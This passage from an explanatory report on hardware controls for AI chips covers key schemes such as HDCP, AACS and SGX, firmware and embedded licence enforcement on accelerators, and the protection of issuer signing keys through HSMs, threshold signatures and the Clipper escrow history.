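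Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to copy the key. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on "diversion" attacks, in which a client checks a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a different machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A search for duplicate identities would not detect this attack, because only one machine holds the key.

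### HDCP: different keys that were not independent

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a display to prevent recording. The original version gave each device a different set of secret keys, but it calculated all of them from one secret table, and the calculation was easy to reverse.

The table contained 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers. It was symmetric, so the number in row 3, column 7 was the same as the number in row 7, column 3. Each device had a public vector of 20 ones and 20 zeros. The licensing body added up the 20 columns that the ones selected and gave the device the resulting 40 numbers as its private keys. When a player was connected to a display, the two exchanged public vectors, and each added up whichever of its own private keys the other's vector selected. Because the table was symmetric,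 both got the same total, which they used as a shared secret. The method needed only simple addition and no server, which suited cheap electronics.

In mathematical terms, a device with public vector *u* held the private keys *T*·*u*, where *T* was the secret table. A 2×2 table shows how this works. To keep the numbers simple, the example allows vectors with entries other than 0 and 1, and leaves out the step that kept HDCP's totals to 56 bits:

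```
T = | 3  5 |
    | 5  2 |
```

A player with the public vector (1, 2) receives the first column plus twice the second, so its private keys are (13, 9). A display with the public vector (2, 1) receives (11, 12). The player combines its keys with the display's vector and gets 2×13 + 1×9 = 35, and the display combines its keys with the player's vector and gets 1×11 + 2×12 = 35.

An attacker who has opened both devices can work backwards. Let *a* and *b* be the top row of the table, and *b* and *c* the bottom row. The first private keys of the two devices give

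*a* + 2*b* = 13 and 2*a* + *b* = 11,

so *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The player's other key gives *b* + 2*c* = 9, so *c* = 2. One device alone would not have been enough, because it gives two equations for three unknowns. With the complete table, the attacker can calculate the keys of devices that nobody has opened. A device with the vector (1, 1), for example, must have the keys (8, 7).

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby et al., 2001) showed that the real scheme had the same weakness. The private keys of about 40 devices would reveal the master secret if their public vectors were sufficiently different. Anyone who had the secret could eavesdrop on any connection, clone existing devices and create new ones. The cryptographer Niels Ferguson found the weakness independently and estimated that an experienced person could recover the master secret in two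 weeks with four PCs and 50 displays. He did not publish his details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law.

In September 2010, an anonymous person published the master key online, and Intel confirmed it was genuine. The public never learned whether someone had calculated it from device keys or stolen it from the licensing body. The following year, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used the key to decrypt protected video with a circuit board that cost about €200.

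HDCP could blacklist a device by its public vector, but this did not help once attackers had the master key. They could create another valid vector, or copy one from a popular television that the licensing body would be reluctant to block.

The flaw was the linear calculation. If a maker derives its chips' keys with a strong one-way function, an attacker can open even 40,000 chips without learning the master key. Someone evaluating a key scheme should therefore ask how many chips an attacker must open to calculate the key of an unopened one. For HDCP the number was about 40, so an attacker could get the master key by paying *c* about 40 times. The later version, HDCP 2, gives each receiver its own certified key pair.

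### AACS: a tree of keys for revoking one player

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts Blu-ray discs. A film studio sends the same disc to every player, so it cannot negotiate with each one. If one player's keys leak, new discs have to exclude that player and still work in the others.

A tree of keys makes this possible. With eight players, each player holds its own key, one shared with a neighbour, one shared within its group of four, and one shared by all eight. If player 3's keys leak, the studio encrypts the disc's key separately with player 4's own key, the key shared by players 1 and 2, and the key shared by players 5 to 8. Every player except player 3 can open one of these copies. With about a million players, each would hold 21 keys, and excluding one player would take 20 encrypted copies. AACS uses a tree scheme devised by Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech that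 needs fewer copies, at most 2*r* − 1 to exclude *r* players.

Players in such a tree share many keys, but an attacker who opens forty AACS players and combines all their keys still cannot read a disc that excludes those forty. HDCP gave each device different keys, yet combining the keys of forty opened devices revealed the keys of all the others.

Revocation has no effect on discs already sold, and attackers can extract keys from another player. When AACS revoked leaked keys in 2007, hackers had a replacement at about the time new discs reached shops. Product makers may also be unwilling to enforce strict rules. SGX.Fail found that PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition discs, accepted computers with outdated SGX protection because requiring users to update their firmware was impractical.

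AI accelerators that request individual licences don't need a tree, because the issuer can refuse one serial number. An issuer that sent the same licence to every chip wouldn't need one either. It could sign a licence that was valid for all chips except those on a list, and each chip would check the list for its own serial number. This works because a licence can be public. AACS can't do the same because the film on a disc has to stay secret from excluded players, so every player needs secret keys.

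### The SGX global wrapping key

Real chips may combine these schemes. Each Intel processor with SGX has two root keys of its own, one for attestation and one for sealing data. Intel encrypts both with a 128-bit "global wrapping key" that many processors share, then burns the encrypted keys into the fuses. An attacker who reads the fuses of one processor therefore gets only encrypted keys.

Lauverjat writes in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that all chips made from the same mask (the pattern used to print their circuits) share a wrapping key. CyberMaterial says the key is shared across a whole microarchitecture, which may include more chips.

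In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the two root keys from an Intel processor, after what heise online calls several years of tinkering. Intel (2024) replied that he had physical access to the system, which lacked the latest security updates and a recommended manufacturing setting. The keys were also still encrypted. Lauverjat, whose employer sells products based on protected enclaves, called the weakness real but not exploitable. But he warned that the attestation of affected processors now depended on the secrecy of the wrapping key, which encrypts the root keys. He thought a software flaw was more likely to expose the wrapping key than examining the chip under a microscope.

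According to Intel (2026), Ermolov announced on 31 March 2026 that he had obtained the wrapping key itself from a Gemini Lake processor. In March 2025, he had already described extracting the key that encrypts the fuse secrets of a separate Intel security processor. All chips of the same microarchitecture shared that key too. Intel responded in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that its analysis had not changed.

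According to Intel, the 2026 problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, two families of low-power processors sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron J and N. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's server technology for protecting whole virtual machines, is not affected. Intel again said that Ermolov had worked on an outdated and poorly configured system, using flaws that it had addressed as early as 2017. Neither Ermolov nor Intel estimated what the attack would cost in these accounts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20709* (2026) rates the problem's severity as medium, because an attacker needs physical access and special internal knowledge, but rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high.

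An attacker with the wrapping key can decrypt the root keys of any affected processor whose encrypted keys they have also extracted, and can then forge that processor's attestations. The encrypted keys differ from one processor to the next, so the attacker has to extract them from each one. Unmitigated Risk concludes that "the entire key hierarchy" rooted in the fuses is compromised for this generation of processors, which is too strong if it means that the attacker now has every processor's keys. The blog is right that no update can change the fuses, so a processor whose encrypted keys have already leaked can't recover. It also notes that nobody has demonstrated the same attack on current server chips.

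Ermolov, quoted in Unmitigated Risk, concluded more broadly that the break shows the hardware root-of-trust approach "is not unshakable". For Gemini Lake, the unique keys limited the damage when the shared key failed. If Intel had used one root key for all of these processors, extracting it once would have exposed them all.

Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if their attestation ever failed completely. In a follow-up notice, Intel reported the milder step of making "informational changes" to its attestation service so that entries for one of the two affected processor versions refer to a security advisory. Intel is also retiring SGX, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the company will rely on TDX instead.

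An accelerator maker could reasonably use a shared wrapping key as a second barrier, but it should calculate the cost of attacking each chip as if that key were already public, so that the cost depends on how hard it is to read one chip's fuses. The maker can also derive the keys that firmware uses from the chip's root secret and a security version number, as Positive Technologies describes for Intel's separate security processor. If a firmware flaw exposes these keys, the maker fixes the flaw and raises the version number, and the chip derives new ones. But an attacker who has the decrypted root secret can still calculate the keys for every future version.

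## Tying a chip's operation to a licence

A chip can use a public key to verify that a licence is genuine. It must also check whether the licence applies to it, whether it has used the licence before, and how much of the allowance remains, and it must stop when none remains. An owner can attack any of these additional steps without forging a signature.

### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors with licensed features. It launched Intel On Demand in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) compared the service to renting a film. Customers could pay once to activate a feature, such as a built-in accelerator for moving data, or pay according to use.

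To activate a feature, software writes a certificate and then a signed licence into the processor's permanent memory. The hardware checks the licence and fully enables the feature after a restart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs*, each licence covers only one processor socket.

Intel On Demand shows that a chipmaker can build licence checks for individual chips into a mainstream product. It is weaker evidence that such checks would withstand an attack, because the processor worked without a licence and a customer who bypassed the check would have gained only extra features. One-time activations also never needed renewal, so those customers didn't depend on Intel's continued approval.

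TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the service and suggests this is likely because it was unpopular. Owners of AI accelerators would have more reason to object if their chips stopped working entirely without a licence.

### A licence delivered by firmware

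*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) set out a minimal scheme for licensing a whole accelerator. The CNAS and RAND reports had already outlined the idea, known as offline licensing. Petrie wanted a version that chipmakers could send to existing chips as a firmware update. He estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months and a more robust version roughly six, compared with two to four years for a hardware version.

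The licence is a small file containing a chip number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with the issuing key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at an illustrative 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in a little under eight days. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can email the chip number to the regulator and carry the licence into the data centre.

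After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It checks the signature, compares the chip number in the licence with the chip's own, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

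These checks require each chip's number to be stored in memory that the owner can read but not change. Otherwise, an owner could write the same number into a thousand chips and run them all on one licence. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. Keeping the key there requires no new hardware, but anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key can replace the regulator's key with another.

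The record of used licences is harder to protect because the chip has to update it. In ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy of the record and use the same licence again. Signing the record wouldn't help, since the earlier copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers a counter made of one-time fuses, which can only go up, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. A chip with 100 fuses and a five-year life could use one licence every 18 days on average. Restarts also use up licences, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. If the same chip restarted every week, it would run out of fuses in less than two years.

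O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to preserve a count of the chip's use through a power cut. The chip could save the count to flash memory every hour and use a capacitor to power one last save if the supply fails. It could also round up the recorded use each time it starts, so that an owner who cuts the power loses part of the allowance. Either way, the owner must not be able to rewrite the memory.

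A chip without secure memory could request permission every time it starts. It would generate a nonce and accept only a licence signed for that nonce. This prevents old licences from being reused without the chip having to store a record of them, but the chip can't start until the regulator replies.

### The meter and the halt

Petrie meters clock cycles because all AI chips can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. An owner who slows the clock gets more days out of a licence, but no more computation.

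A licence measured in cycles never expires if nobody uses it, so owners could build up a reserve of licences in case the regulator later refused them more. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing new ones. A real-time clock would allow licences to expire on a fixed date, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might try to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

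An owner might also tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signals. To detect this, the chip could compare several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they disagree. Without that penalty, the owner could keep trying until the readings matched. The chip also has to check the meter frequently, preferably as part of an operation that no useful program can avoid.

When the allowance runs out, Petrie's chip stops completely. Ansari describes a RAND version that instead reduces performance to 1% of normal, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100. That would rule out most large training runs, but an honest owner whose licence was late could still test the equipment.

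The table lists what each part relies on and possible signs of its failure. These signs are inferences from the design, and Petrie does not list them.

| Part | What it relies on | Possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | Memory that the owner cannot change | Two chips report the same number |
| Licence number | A record that can only count upwards | A chip keeps running after its owner stops requesting licences |
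| Usage meter | Clock signals that the owner cannot alter | Licences last longer than the chip's electricity use suggests |
| Halt | A frequent check that programs cannot avoid | An inspector finds a chip working with no allowance left |
| Secure boot | The manufacturer's signing key and a minimum firmware version | The chip's attestation shows an unapproved or outdated version |
| Licence signature | The secrecy of the issuing key | The chip reports a licence number that the regulator never issued |

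Most of these signs appear only if the chip still reports accurately or an inspector can visit. When a chip stops requesting licences, a regulator cannot tell from that alone whether it can now run without them, has broken down or is in storage. Requiring owners to return broken chips would make it harder for them to explain missing ones.

### Old firmware, faulty firmware and Nvidia's mining limit

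An owner can avoid the licence requirement by loading firmware that does not enforce it. Secure boot blocks firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but releases from before the requirement also have valid signatures. The chip therefore also needs rollback protection, which records the oldest permitted version number and allows that number only to increase. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features. Petrie infers that the H100 could support offline licensing, although it is unclear how much secure memory it has free.

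For chips already sold, someone has to install the update and raise the minimum version. Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. These incentives would work on owners who want to keep dealing with the manufacturer, but probably not on smugglers who already have their chips.

Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining shows how a manufacturer can accidentally undo its own control. The GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, was supposed to detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks of launch, Nvidia released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. In 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the affected models.

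Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to implement than the mining limit because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. But a manufacturer could still sign a faulty release that let the chip run without a licence. Rollback protection wouldn't block that release if it was newer than the one it replaced. The manufacturer could publish a correction, but the chip's owner would have little reason to install it.

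Petrie thought in 2024 that firmware licensing might be possible within a year. Two years later, Ansari still rated licensing built on existing commercial security features as "near-term", and judged that versions able to resist a state with physical access to the chip would require research and development.

### Why the permission expires

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that an "off" command cannot reliably reach a stolen chip that is in an unknown place, disconnected from the internet and physically shielded. The owner could block the command by unplugging a cable. With an expiring licence, blocking messages only stops the owner from getting the next licence. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, the term for a control that stops a train when the driver lets go.

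The length of each licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If every chip in DeepSeek's 56-day training run had received a two-month licence at the start, a regulator who refused to issue any more could not have interrupted the run. With daily licences, a refusal would take effect within a day, but an outage of more than a day could also stop honest owners' chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

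### Thousands of small checks

Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the accelerator, and each block checks its own licence. This avoids the firmware scheme's dependence on a few components.

A block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on. It generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the chip sends to the issuer, usually through the owner. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit. A valid licence raises the block's allowance. Each operation then lowers it by one, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

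Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs, so an attacker can't simply disconnect it. Some blocks might do additions, but Petrie's simplest example is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If the switch stops, the data doesn't arrive and the calculation goes wrong. The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip need less protection, because tampering with them can't make a block accept a false licence.

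The allowance disappears when the power goes off, so the owner has no saved balance to restore. However, every block then needs a new licence after a power cut. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have to exchange messages with the issuer for each one before it could resume work.

The blocks themselves would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks, the total is

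40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This assumes that the blocks' share of the area matches their share of the transistors. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the blocks would be a small part of the chip. Fitting them in could be harder than finding the space, because designers have to place them where a slight delay won't slow down the rest of the chip.

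### How likely a nonce is to repeat

An old licence would work again if a block generated a nonce that the issuer had already signed. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day, and five years of use:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences.

The paper gives the result as 36 × 10¹², which would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 10⁻²⁵ with the larger count and 10⁻²⁶ with the smaller one. Even if an owner restarted a chip with 10,000 blocks every second for five years, the chance of any match would be less than one in a trillion.

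The calculation assumes that the random number generators work properly. If a fault or sabotage left only 32 unpredictable bits, there would be about 4.3 billion possible nonces, and 36 trillion licences would cover each one about 8,000 times. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

A block that uses a licence counter instead of random numbers would need about 2,000 bits of one-time-programmable memory for five years of daily licences. Writing these bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to disable, so the designer would have to ensure that the block couldn't accept a licence without advancing its counter.

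The number of licences could be a bigger practical problem than repeated nonces. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the issuer would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 per second. It could sign many nonces together, but each block would then need a way to confirm that the batch included its own nonce.

Each chip with 10,000 blocks would also send out 160 kilobytes of nonces at a time. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need. He acknowledges that any such channel could worry operators of isolated data centres, because it might be used to smuggle out data.

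### What redundancy protects against

Attackers usually have an advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weakness. Petrie argues that the embedded off-switch reverses this, since an attacker would have to get past every security block without damaging the chip.

This is a good argument if the attacker has to defeat each block separately. Suppose the attacker alters each block physically, each alteration succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the chip. The chance of succeeding on all *n* blocks is *p*ⁿ. With a 99.9% success rate and 10,000 blocks, that is

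0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one chip in 22,000.

If a failed attempt does no damage, the attacker can try again, and the extra blocks only add time and cost. Unlocking a chip would take about a week at one minute per block, so a hundred workstations could unlock 10,000 chips in less than two years. But if the gain per chip is $20,000, as in the earlier illustrative cost model, the attack is unprofitable if it costs more than $2 per block.

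An attacker may not have to defeat every block, depending on how much of the chip they want to use. Petrie says in one place that they must defeat every block and in another that they must defeat the majority. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some defective cores switched off. If an attacker could isolate the locked parts in a similar way, defeating 60% of the blocks might make 60% of the chip usable. Designers can reduce this risk by placing blocks on data paths that the whole chip shares.

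Redundancy doesn't protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. If a design error makes a block accept an invalid licence, 10,000 copies of the block will all accept it. A program that used only circuits outside the blocks' control would need no licence, and an attacker who stole the issuing key could create licences that every block would accept. If there is a 1% chance that attackers will find a weakness like this, adding more blocks can't reduce the risk of losing control of the whole design below 1%.

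Disturbing the power supply could affect many blocks at once, so they may not fail independently. Petrie suggests having the blocks run critical checks at random times, so that one disturbance is unlikely to disrupt them all. Detectors could also reset a block's allowance when they sense an attack. Both measures would have to work across the whole chip, and an error in the detector's design would appear in every copy.

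### Using different kinds of block

To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing the public-key blocks with the symmetric-key and cryptography-free kinds described earlier, and varying the blocks' physical layouts and signature algorithms. If a chip needs three kinds of block to work and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each, the chance of breaking all three is 0.1%. The chances may not be independent if all the blocks were designed by the same engineers or with the same faulty software.

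Using different blocks doesn't remove every weakness they share. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to check that several blocks control every path for computation and data. If one issuer held the keys for all the blocks, a thief could still steal all the keys at once. Separate issuers would reduce that risk, but a failure at any one of them could then stop the chips.

More blocks also make a legitimate owner's chip more likely to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one, or about 20 chips in a cluster of 2,048. Designers could let a chip tolerate a few failed blocks, but then an attacker could leave the same number locked and still use the chip.

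The embedded off-switch is still only a proposal. Petrie reports no test in silicon, and Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning that they lack working prototypes. Ansari also notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

Researchers could begin with FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can reconfigure. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using them to test anti-tamper methods when chip designers won't cooperate. An FPGA prototype could show whether the licence exchange works and whether programs can avoid the blocks, but not how hard the blocks would be to alter on a real accelerator.

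Building the blocks into an accelerator would require substantial help from its designer. NVIDIA states in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and objects to controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. An owner would know about an expiring licence when buying the chip, but would still need someone else's approval to keep using it. Chip designers might therefore adopt such a system only if governments required it or offered something in return, such as permission to sell to more customers. US Representative Bill Foster has announced plans for a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

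## Guarding the keys that authorise chips

Checking licences with a public key leaves no secret on the chip to steal, but anyone who steals the issuer's private key can sign licences for every chip that accepts its signatures. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a key that covers a million chips would be worth $20 billion to a thief.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also considers an attacker who destroys the key instead of stealing it. If every copy were gone, nobody could renew a licence, and the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups guard against this, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. An issuer therefore has to weigh theft against loss in almost every decision about the key.

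### Storing and using the key

Petrie recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules (HSMs) behind strong physical access controls. An HSM can sign licences without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the computer that sends signing requests can still request forged licences, but only until the issuer discovers the break-in, whereas a stolen copy of the key would keep working after that.

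If a licence can carry any allowance, an intruder with only brief access could request a century's worth for each chip. The chip should therefore limit how much any one licence can add. The HSM can also count its signatures, and the issuer can compare the count with the number of licences it meant to sign.

An HSM is safer without a network connection, but signing 230,000 licences per second, as in the earlier example, requires one. The usual solution is to keep a root key offline and use it a few times a year to certify subordinate keys, which sign the licences. Each chip stores only the root public key, which it uses to check the subordinate key's certificate. It then uses the subordinate public key to check the licence. Because the root key stays offline, someone who breaks into the licence server can get a subordinate key but not the root key.

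This helps only if the chips eventually stop accepting the stolen subordinate key. A chip without a reliable clock can't detect that a certificate has expired, and an owner who has the stolen key won't load a newer certificate. The issuer could instead certify each subordinate key for a range of licence numbers, such as 1 to 30. Once a chip's licence counter passed 30, the chip would reject any further licences signed with that key.

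Giving each batch of chips its own key also limits the damage from a theft, provided that the thief can't take all the keys at once. If the issuer keeps twenty batch keys in one HSM, with the same administrators, a single break-in may expose all twenty.

People who create or use a root key often do so in a signing ceremony, a scripted session in which they watch one another and log each step. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes a similar procedure for the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key. The government programmed the chips in a room built for secret intelligence work, with an officer from each agency present. Neither officer could operate the programming machine. If one had to step out, everyone left, and it took both officers to unlock the room again.

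Each agency brought its own random numbers on a sealed disk, and the officers added more by typing. Afterwards they wrote their logs, erased the keys from the workstation and locked its hard disk in a safe with two locks. They carried the key halves back in numbered packages that would show tampering. Denning and Smid described these safeguards but did not assess how well they worked.

The machine programmed about 120 chips an hour, so a million accelerators would take it 8,300 hours, or almost a year of continuous operation. Close supervision of this kind therefore suits a root key, which the issuer creates once, better than a million device keys.

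### Two signing keys that failed

Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software that Sony had signed. In 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow showed that it could recreate Sony's private key. According to *Not Playing Randomly* (2018), this broke the signatures on both the console's programs and its hypervisor, the software that supervises them.

Sony used the ECDSA signature method, which needs a new secret random number for every signature. Grieu (2011) reported that Sony's signing code had reused one number across several signatures. Two such signatures give two equations with two unknowns, the random number and the private key, and any laptop can solve them. Storing the key more securely would not have helped, because Sony's own signatures revealed it.

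SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reports that the hacker George Hotz published the console's root key four days later. Anyone could then sign code that the console would accept as Sony's. Sony sued Hotz and settled within months, but the key stayed public.

The case is relevant to licensing because the main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also uses ECDSA. An issuer that signed 20 billion licences a day would need a new random number for each one, and a single repeat could expose the key. A common remedy is to calculate the number from the message and the private key, so that it doesn't depend on a random number generator. An auditor can also search the signatures for repeats without access to the key.

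In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ used an ordinary network break-in to steal files from Nvidia, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency mining limit from its gaming cards. After the group published the certificates, other attackers used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. The certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware on Nvidia's chips, so the theft did not defeat secure boot on its GPUs. But it does show that an expiry date offers no protection if the device checking the signature ignores it. An issuer should also destroy retired private keys, because it no longer needs them and a thief could still use them.

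### Dividing the key among several people

An issuer can reduce its dependence on any one person or building by dividing the key. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and the issuer wants any three of five keyholders to be able to recover it. The issuer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to define a curve that equals 7 at *x* = 0:

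*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five keyholders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points determine the whole curve, including its value at zero. The first three keyholders, for example, can calculate

3×12 − 3×21 + 34 = 7.

Two keyholders can fit a curve of this kind through their points for any possible secret. The real method uses remainders after division by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

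Shamir's method protects the key in storage. But to sign a licence, the keyholders have to combine their shares on a machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key. Whoever controlled the machine that first split the key could have copied it too.

Threshold signatures remove this weakness. In a Schnorr signature, a common alternative to ECDSA, the signer calculates

*s* = *r* + *e*·*x*,

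where *x* is the private key, *r* is a fresh random number and *e* is a number derived from the message. If two people hold *x*₁ and *x*₂, which add up to *x*, each can choose a random number and calculate their own part:

*s*₁ = *r*₁ + *e*·*x*₁ and *s*₂ = *r*₂ + *e*·*x*₂.

The sum of the two parts is a valid signature for the whole key, although neither person has seen the other's share. In a three-of-five scheme, the participants first multiply their shares by weights, such as the 3, −3 and 1 above. They can also create the shares jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place. Real protocols need more steps to guard against participants who cheat.

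ECDSA is harder to split in this way because signing involves dividing by the secret random number. Threshold versions exist, but they are more complicated. Building an ECDSA check into the silicon therefore makes the issuer's work harder, so the chip designer should decide how the issuer will sign before choosing the circuit.

Petrie mentions another form of quorum, multisignature, in which each keyholder has a complete key. For a three-of-five rule, the chip would store five public keys and require three valid signatures. The chip's record can then show who approved a licence. But thousands of security blocks would each need to store more keys and check more signatures. With a threshold signature, each block checks only one signature against one public key, however many people helped produce the signature.

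People cannot inspect 230,000 licences per second with either method. They could approve a subordinate key and let the licence server use it, or each keyholder could run an automated server with its own list of chips to refuse. The second arrangement keeps the quorum's protection for every licence, but enough servers to form a quorum must stay online.

### How many keyholders to require

Suppose there are five keyholders. In a given year, each has a 5% chance of having their share stolen and a 5% chance of losing it, and these events are independent. All these figures are illustrative. If the issuer needs *k* shares to sign, the chance that thieves obtain enough is

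P(theft) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(5−*i*), for *i* from *k* to 5.

C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keyholders from five. The issuer can no longer sign if it loses 6 − *k* or more shares, so the same formula, with *i* starting at 6 − *k*, gives the chance of this happening.

| Shares needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that the issuer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 3 in 10 million |
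| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 3 in 10 million | 23% |

A single keyholder would have a 5% chance of having the key stolen within a year and a 5% chance of losing it. Requiring three of five keyholders to approve each authorisation reduces both risks to about 0.12%. Requiring all five makes theft extremely unlikely, but gives the issuer almost a one-in-four chance of losing control of its chips within a year.

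Stolen shares also accumulate. Over five years, each share has a 23% chance of being stolen, and the chance that thieves collect three of them rises to about 8%. The keyholders can prevent this build-up by periodically replacing their shares with new ones for the same key, which makes a single old share useless. Doing this every year would reduce the five-year risk to about 0.6%. The chips wouldn't need to change, because the public key stays the same.

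All of these results assume independence, which is easy to violate by accident. Three keyholders might buy the same model of HSM or employ the same contractor. If their offices are in one country, a court there could order all three to sign. Suppose some common cause has a 1% chance each year of exposing three shares at once. The total chance of theft is then about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure in the table. As with flaws shared by many security blocks, adding more keyholders won't remove this shared risk. The issuer should choose keyholders with different employers, equipment and legal systems, and vary the signing software, since a fault like Sony's could affect every keyholder who ran the same program.

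### The Clipper chip and key escrow

Key escrow means depositing a copy or shares of a key with a third party, who may release it under set conditions. The Clipper chip is the best-known attempt to build key escrow into hardware. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that AT&T announced a telephone encryption device in 1992. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T, Blaze's employer at the time, to replace the device's encryption with a new system, Clipper, which the government announced in April 1993. The government promised to let companies export products containing the chip, while export rules barred the export of other strong encryption.

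Each Clipper chip had its own 80-bit unit key. When the chip was programmed, a workstation split this key into two halves, one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and one for the Treasury. The unit key was the XOR of the halves, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so the halves 1011 and 0110 would give the key 1101. Someone with only one half could not rule out any possible key.

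For each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary session key. Each chip then sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" along with the encrypted conversation. This field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the chip's unit key, and a 16-bit checksum to detect alterations. The chip encrypted the entire field with a family key shared by all Clipper chips. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would use the family key to read the serial number, then ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's unit key.

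A thief with the family key could have read the serial number in any intercepted field and learned which devices were communicating, but not what people said. Denning and Smid add that someone who knew the family key and the secret algorithms could build devices that worked with Clipper but bypassed the escrow. Splitting the unit key protected it in the agencies' safes, but the complete key still existed in the programming workstation and in the machine that decrypted calls for the police.

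In 1994, Blaze found a way around the escrow using a card that the National Security Agency had given him. A receiving chip would not decrypt a message without a valid access field. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify the session key inside the field and had to rely on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a sender could find a false field that the receiving chip would accept but the police couldn't use. Denning and Smid put the average time to find one at about 42 minutes.

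They replied that this was too slow for telephone calls, and that AT&T's device gave an attacker no way to test false fields. Later cards could also count failed attempts and lock themselves. These are reasonable answers to that flaw, but Blaze did not think a sturdier mechanism would have saved Clipper. He thought the growing database of keys was too attractive to thieves, and that the required hardware made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. Only AT&T built a full product around the system. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up on escrow and relaxed its export rules.

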